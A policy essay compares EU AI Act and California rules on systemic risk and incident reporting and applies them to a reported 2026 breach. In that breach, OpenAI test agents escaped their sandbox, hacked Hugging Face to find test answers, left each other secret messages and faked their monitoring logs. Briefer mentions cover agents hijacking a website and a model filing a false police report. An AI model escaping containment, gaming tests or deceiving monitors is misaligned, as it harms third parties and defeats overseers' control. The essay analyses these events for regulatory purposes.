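*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets out two ways a model can enter the category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model whose training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A company can therefore use training compute to tell whether the law is likely to cover its model. The second is for the European Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

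The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the capability condition, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas the judge in *MetLife* faulted regulators for failing to make their case.

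Designation requires more work from the Commission. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which cover the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could therefore designate a small distilled model that California's compute threshold would miss. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

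The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold itself, whereas California's technology department can only recommend a change to the Legislature. The Commission does this through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act directs the Commission to use this power when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls the threshold "initial" and says it should be adjusted over time. The threshold was still 10^25 after legislators amended the Act in July 2026.

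It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the 10^25 threshold. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. But the largest training runs have also grown, so the threshold now covers models well behind the frontier. Since the law is aimed at the most advanced models, that is a reason to raise it.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this leaves a loophole for powerful models that companies are still testing internally. The loophole is narrower for models that later go on sale because, according to a European Commission explainer, the stages of a model's development do not count as separate models. A provider must also notify the Commission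 as soon as it knows that a model will meet the condition, which suggests that legislators expected some duties to begin early. The exclusion is a more serious problem when a company never intends to sell the model. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering a developer's "use" of its own model.

### The missing list

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced any designations.

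The AI Office must have some idea of which companies belong on the list, because its first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026, included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission did not publish all their names. In September the Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

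The duty to publish the list is subject to the protection of trade secrets. The name of a model already on sale can hardly be secret, but listing it could suggest that its developer used more than 10^25 operations, and most developers keep their compute figures private. This might justify withholding details, but it's a weak reason to withhold the whole list.

The Commission has been much more open under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates large online platforms. On 31 August 2026, it designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the DSA and gave them until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Anyone can therefore look up ChatGPT's status under the DSA, but not whether the Commission considers the models behind it a systemic risk under the AI Act.

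### How the Code of Practice fills the gap

Most of the practical content of "systemic risk" comes from the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Outside experts led the drafting, and the Commission allows providers to show compliance with the Act by following the code. Providers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance another way.

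The code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to cause;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks that a model makes possible;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

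California's definition covers versions of the first three but not manipulation. None of the four has a casualty or damage threshold.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then analyse whether each risk meets the Act's definition, and consider features such as how fast the harm would spread, how hard it would be to reverse and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. They must also assess any risk they conclude is systemic.

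The weakness is that the provider makes these decisions about its own model. Suppose a provider finds that its new model discriminates against job applicants with foreign names. If its older models did so just as much, the provider can say the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it out.

Hacker and colleagues describe the list of four risks as a compromise between people in the negotiations who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. They call the absence of fundamental rights from the list a significant gap and doubt that the search for further risks will fill it. The Commission's view may be broader than the code's list. Its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (July 2026) names the same four risks and adds "threats to fundamental rights".

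The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must justify how it uses these tiers, leave a safety margin, and not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The code does not set the tiers, so one company could put its limit for biological risk at a model that lets a trained virologist work faster, and another at a model that lets a biology student make a known virus. Both could comply if they explained their choices well enough.

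In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. Providers decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible but leave them to the companies. This would help outsiders see that the two companies above had different limits for biological risk, but not which limit was safe.

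Another objection is constitutional. EU case law requires the legislature to set the essential rules on a subject, but a voluntary code now supplies much of the meaning of "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues cite similar concerns that such a vague term delegates too much political discretion. The objection would be much stronger if the code were binding.

### What counts as a serious incident

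The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
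- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is separate from that of systemic risk, so a provider may have to report a single death even if the event had no effect on the wider market and could never have spread. The wording is also awkward for models because it refers to an AI *system*, which is usually a finished product, and a model's developer may learn about a death only from the company that built the product.

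The Act does not define "serious", "irreversible" or "indirectly". The best evidence of how the European Commission understands these terms is its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The draft covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and explicitly excludes models with systemic risk, but the rules for both use the same definition of "serious incident". Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but legislators then postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027.

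The draft illustrates "indirectly" with software that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. The software's error counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This test is stricter than California's "materially contribute", and Gomez and colleagues found it unworkable when harm builds up over many conversations. The draft also excludes harm from a user's wrong and unexpected use of a system. This exclusion makes sense for a single-purpose tool but is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything.

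The draft gives more guidance on harm to health than California's SB 53 does. Its definition of serious harm includes both anything that puts a person in hospital and any psychological disease that keeps someone from significant life activities. SB 53 leaves a court to decide whether such a disease counts.

Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage isn't decisive, but it should "in any case" exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. Wrecking a €400 bicycle could therefore be serious, while €90 million of damage to a €2 billion power station would not be, because that is only 4.5 percent. The draft also mentions effects on people's livelihoods and on the surrounding area, but these don't seem to override the 5 percent minimum. A percentage works well for deciding whether an owner has lost the use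 of something, but it is a poor measure of a disaster's size.

The draft treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure or destroys essential records that nobody can reconstruct. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 would probably not have qualified, since most of the computers worked again within days. Providers must report these disruptions within two days, often before anyone can know whether the damage is permanent. The draft sensibly recommends that providers send an initial report if they are unsure.

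The clause on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious", so on its face any breach is reportable. The Commission reads the clause as covering only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because otherwise authorities would receive many unnecessary reports. That policy is reasonable, but it adds a condition that legislators left out, much as the US Supreme Court did in *Bond*.

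### Reporting deadlines

For models with systemic risk, the Commission published a separate reporting template on 4 November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records. It follows the information requirements of the Code of Practice, which also sets deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives them as follows:

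| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

After its first report, the provider must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The deadline for first reporting a death or a disruption of infrastructure can start running on a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. According to act legal, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

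The cybersecurity row goes beyond Article 3(49), which doesn't mention cybersecurity. Under the code, a signatory should report stolen weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt, which SB 53 does not require. But a provider that hasn't signed could argue that the Act itself requires no report until one of the four listed harms occurs.

Because a developer may never hear about the harm its model does, the code also requires signatories to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Signatories can group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. Reports include data on near misses only if it is connected to a serious incident, so a provider that narrowly avoids a disaster usually does not have to report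 it.

Less than two weeks after these rules became enforceable, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, a lawmaker who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

### Dangerous models and covered models

Hacker and colleagues' main criticism is that the Act confuses whether a model poses a systemic risk with whether the law should cover it. Less advanced models can also cause large-scale harm, although the Act's wording implies that only the most advanced models can pose systemic risk. Image generators well behind the frontier, for example, have produced fake nude pictures of real people.

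It also creates what the paper calls a "moving target problem". Suppose a company releases the world's most capable model and millions of people use it. Two years later, ten other models are better. The old model has the same abilities and users and can do the same damage, but its risks stop counting as systemic because it no longer matches the most advanced models. If progress stalled instead, dozens of models might be about equally good, and nobody could say which were the "most advanced".

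The compute presumption makes this less of a problem in practice. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations stays above the current threshold however old it gets, and its provider would have to persuade the Commission that it no longer belonged in the category. The problem would become serious if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 to keep up with the state of the art. Models between the old and new thresholds would then immediately lose the presumption, even though they were no safer than before.

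A defender of the Act could reply that an old model adds little danger once there are better models that are just as easy to misuse. But if companies guard their new models well while anyone can download the old one, an attacker will probably choose the old one.

The more persuasive defence is that the AI Office can't supervise every model and small companies need a simple way to tell that they are exempt. Hacker and colleagues accept this, and would let the law limit its duties by training compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size, as long as it stated these limits openly and kept them out of the definition of systemic risk. American banking law did roughly this, so officials could treat the failure of two banks below the automatic threshold as systemic.

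Separating the two questions would mainly affect the large models already covered by the law, and would not by itself bring in any small ones. Providers of large models use the definition of systemic risk to decide which risks to assess, so without the word "specific", a company could no longer leave out discrimination on the ground that older models discriminate just as much. Providers would have more to assess, and would probably object that they could no longer tell where their duties ended.

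The Commission could designate some less advanced models under the existing text, which covers models with an equivalent "impact" even if their capabilities are weaker. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research centre, examines reach as one possible basis for doing so. But if the Commission designated a model mainly because many people used it, the provider could argue that Article 3(65) still requires a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. A court would then have to decide whether reach could make up for a lack of capability.

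## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: the definitions applied

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. There are no reports of injuries.

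California's SB 53 was the only state law that could have required a report at the time, because New York and Illinois don't enforce theirs until 2027.

### Three categories that require harm

SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the breach fell outside three of them because it did not cause the harm those categories require.

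The category for stolen or altered model weights doesn't fit in any case, because there is no sign that anybody took or altered OpenAI's.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but the loss-of-control category requires a death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also covered property damage, which Hugging Face might have been able to show because intruders had got into one of its databases. The breach may therefore fall outside the category only because legislators deleted property damage from the draft.

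The breach partly fits the category for a catastrophic risk that materialises. SB 53's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, which describes the breach almost exactly, but the damage was far below $1 billion. On the broader reading of this category, OpenAI would still have had to report the breach if its test had created a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar loss. The Attorney General's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but that does not establish that a loss of that size was foreseeable.

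### The deception category

The remaining category covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if this causes no injury. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find each of these elements uncertain.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

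Better evidence came on 26 August, when the evaluation group METR published an investigation with Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring is a very clear case of this kind of deception.

SB 53 makes an exception for some evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to find out whether its models could hack a target in a controlled environment, not whether they would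 deceive its staff or attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena think the third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and nothing close to mass injury. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do. If that were enough, almost every new model would meet this element.

SB 53 does not specify what the risk must have increased from. Its test is what an incident "demonstrates", and an incident can demonstrate a risk that was already there. The models had the same abilities the day before the breach, so in one sense the breach added no risk, but it showed that they could leave a test environment and attack another company for days, and that OpenAI's monitoring had not stopped them. This is much stronger evidence of danger than a higher score on a hacking test. A company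 could still reasonably argue that the breach did not show a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

A report is also less likely because all three elements must be met. Suppose a company's lawyers give each element a 60 percent chance of being met. If the elements are independent, the chance that all three are met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The lawyers could in good faith advise against reporting, even though they think each element is probably met.

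### California's answer

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence about the faked logs, so the strongest argument for the deception category was not yet public.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it doesn't explain why this breach was exempt. The Hugging Face breach differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident at an AI company, such as a criminal stealing payroll records, because AI models carried out the attack.

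The law's stated purposes support a broader reading than officials adopted. In a finding reproduced by AGORA, the legislature called timely reporting essential so that authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", which implies that an event could be high-risk without being severe. But findings cannot remove a requirement from the definition, and most of the definition's categories require injury.

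California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Neither of the cited laws has a casualty threshold or depends on how much computation a company used to train a model.

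The complaint says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

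The older laws let the state act after the breach, but they don't require a company to report the next one to the state. An SB 53 report on the Hugging Face breach might have added little. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI's public statement already gave more than that. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) also criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. A reporting duty would have been more useful for incidents that OpenAI had not announced. For example, its agents took over a German website in May, but the public learned of it only through a Reuters report months later.

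### The compute explanation

iFeng reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave another reason why the breach escaped regulation: reliance on the threshold of 10^26 operations.

McCandlish's explanation is compatible with the state's answer, since the breach could have failed both the compute test and the harm test, but the evidence for it is much weaker. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and a single model above the threshold could be enough to meet the compute test. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and Anthropic has no access to its figures. McCandlish could speak with more authority about Anthropic's own models, which also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems that summer.

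The two explanations lead to different amendments. If legislators lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations and changed nothing else, a similar breach would probably still go unreported if nobody was hurt. If they removed the injury requirement and kept the threshold at 10^26, a similar breach would be reportable only if at least one of the models met the threshold. To be sure of covering such a breach, legislators would have to change both.

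### A report to Brussels

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report this breach.

The breach clearly did not cause two of the four harms that can make an incident serious under the Act. It did not kill anyone or seriously damage anyone's health, and it did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

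The better arguments concern property and fundamental rights. The cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems might count as serious harm to property if it exceeded the 5 percent minimum in the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems. If the agents took personal data, the breach might also have violated data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. According to KQED, it was still unclear in July whether the agents had taken customers' or partners' data.

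Luck would therefore matter in later cases. Suppose an agent breaks into two companies' databases in the same way. One contains customers' names and addresses, and the other contains only test questions. The first break-in could be a serious incident under the Act, while the second might not be, although both are equally strong evidence that the developer could not contain its agent.

The Code of Practice partly solves this problem for signatories such as OpenAI, because its deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches doesn't depend on the four harms. But Meta, which disclosed a breakout of its own within days of OpenAI's announcement, has not signed the code.

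The Act has an exclusion for research and development, so a company could argue that it has no duty to report a breach caused entirely by unreleased models, even though those may be its most capable models.

In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported a later, recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

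The AI Office does not have to settle that question before it investigates. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Commission's powers to fine companies began on 2 August 2026, after the breach, so OpenAI's original report provides little evidence of what a company would do to avoid a penalty.

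### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". In July he had defended SB 53 to KQED as a strong law but said the work was not finished.

The text of SB 1047 supports this claim fairly well. The final version would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both descriptions fit the Hugging Face breach well, and neither required anyone to be hurt.

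However, SB 1047 also required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have made much the same argument about this requirement as about SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 1047 has the advantage that the company could not also have disputed whether its models were deceptive.

SB 1047 would probably not have covered the models behind the breach either, if McCandlish is right that they were below the compute threshold. Until 2027, the bill would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million, along with some modified versions of them.

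It is much more doubtful that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argued that it could have led to mandatory audits and stronger precautions. The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026 and to give the Attorney General the full report on request, according to the bill summary on Legiplex. But an auditor hired in 2026 might not have finished by July. The bill also banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, which is roughly what OpenAI was doing. Before training a model, developers would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut it down, and those requirements might have helped more.

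### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect those models better throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI said developers should look for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

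The proposed wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach but would exclude other incidents. Bonta's complaint describes a swarm of agents that gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The wording would not cover this because OpenAI is not a third party. It also would not cover an incident in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, because the model didn't have to bypass any security or reveal any secrets to do it.

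The call for monitoring is more valuable, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so poor monitoring may give a company more time to report.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, warned that the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, notes that OpenAI argued in 2025 that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb such costs. Legislators could largely avoid the problem by applying the new duties only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

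OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. Legislators passed two other bills on AI oversight that August, and Newsom signed both. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry and standards for AI auditors, according to the Governor of California. The two laws could improve information about AI risks, but they did not change the four categories of incident.

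On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The review published in November recommended expanding incident reporting as a general aim, without proposing a new definition. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). As of early December 2026, a developer deciding whether to report a similar breach would still have to apply the test OpenAI applied in July.

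### Proof before a report

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the state laws is that the duty to report depends on information that officials may get only from the report. To know whether the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk, an official would need to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, and how they differed from public versions. A good incident report would contain these details.

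The duty isn't strictly circular, because a developer can argue that it already has this information. OpenAI, for example, knew what instructions it had given its models. But the developer still has to judge how serious its own failure was, often within days and with incomplete evidence. Outside investigators didn't publish their account of what the agents had done until late August, more than a month after OpenAI's disclosure. They examined only 18 days of activity and had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

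Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on how much an event is likely to change the understanding of risk. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if they caused no harm. The breach would easily qualify. But "unexpected" is a vague standard too, and a company could avoid reporting by claiming that it had expected its models to misbehave. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the categories over time.

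The usual reply is that a low threshold would produce too many reports. This is a serious concern, because models often misbehave in testing. In November, several nonprofits filed a lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). It describes press reports that AI companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. If officials had to read thousands of long reports about minor failures, they might miss a serious one.

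A small team could still sort three thousand reports a year, or about 12 every working day, if most were short. OpenAI's 80 losses of control would require little paperwork, even at several pages each. Finding staff who could recognise an important report would be harder.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest reducing the burden by letting a company send a brief notice during an incident and a full account afterwards, and combine less urgent events in periodic reports with identifying details removed. California's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, already accepts both incident reports and large developers' periodic summaries of risks from internal use. Legislators could require those summaries to count the escapes a company had contained, and require a prompt separate report whenever a model entered an outsider's systems without permission.

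The concern that officials would receive too many reports is a weak reason to exempt a break-in at another company from reporting, because officials can identify a break-in without deciding whether the model was deceptive or how close it came to a catastrophe. The concern would be a good reason to reject a duty to report every odd test result.

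## Thresholds that AI companies write for themselves

The state laws define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but each large developer decides how capable a model must be before it poses a real risk of one. SB 53 requires the developer to publish its thresholds for that decision in a safety framework and to follow the framework. A company's staff therefore apply the company's own thresholds, and the state can do little more than check whether they kept to them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the law basically asks a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

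### Company definitions of severe harm

OpenAI has two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses much lower figures, close to those in SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules.

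| Text | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| xAI, 2025 framework | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the Preparedness Framework's casualty threshold is about 40 times California's. An accident that killed 500 people would reach ten times SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, but it would not count as severe under the definition that OpenAI uses for its most serious decisions. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

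The Frontier Governance Framework also differs from SB 53 because it counts only "fatalities", while the law gives serious injuries equal weight. An attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would not meet OpenAI's figure. The framework probably doesn't contradict the law, because OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of what its definition includes.

Other companies give fewer numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 developers. Google DeepMind's framework referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, so the outside reviewers of its safety case also had to define it themselves. Meta's framework listed the outcomes it was meant to prevent, and some were fairly small, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended company's computer network. That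 could cost far less than $1 billion and hurt nobody.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. By 2025, the company required safeguards on more dangerous models to stop people from reliably getting help that "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm relative to other available tools".

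The definition of severe harm also affects which dangers a company monitors. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework because the risks did not fit these criteria. A propaganda campaign could swing an election without killing anyone. The Frontier Governance Framework covers the subject again as "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not set any tiers for it.

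### Capability thresholds and tolerable risk

Companies base their thresholds on what a model can do, because nobody can directly measure the chance that it will help to kill thousands of people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines capability thresholds as the points at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. For biological weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

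OpenAI gets from a possible disaster to a decision in several steps:

1. Staff describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and which ability would make that possible.
2. They choose automated tests that approximate the ability, and set in advance a score that would suggest the model has it.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the scores and other evidence, and recommends what to do.
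4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Companies therefore use test scores to estimate a model's abilities, and those abilities to estimate its risk. An error at either stage can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

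British nuclear regulators set targets for probability as well as harm. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the yearly chance of an accident at a nuclear site that would eventually kill 100 or more people to be no more than 1 in 100,000. Its long-term objective is 1 in 10 million. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For industry more generally, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered an intolerable risk if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. California's casualty threshold is nearly the same, but it uses the word "material" instead of a numerical probability.

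Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 AI companies stated a tolerable risk in this form. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives rough numbers for the damage, but no probability that the company would accept. The study scored each framework on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power and aviation, and the scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

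AI companies have a good reason for not giving probabilities. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine those failure rates. If two pumps fail independently, each 1 time in 1,000, both will fail about 1 time in a million. There are no comparable records of models helping people to make pathogens. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

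This is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but a weaker reason to state no limit. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two experts could agree that the remaining chance of a disaster was 1 in 1,000 a year and still disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient. If OpenAI published a limit, they could tell whether the risk exceeded it. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders could also see if the company later relaxed the limit.

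### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

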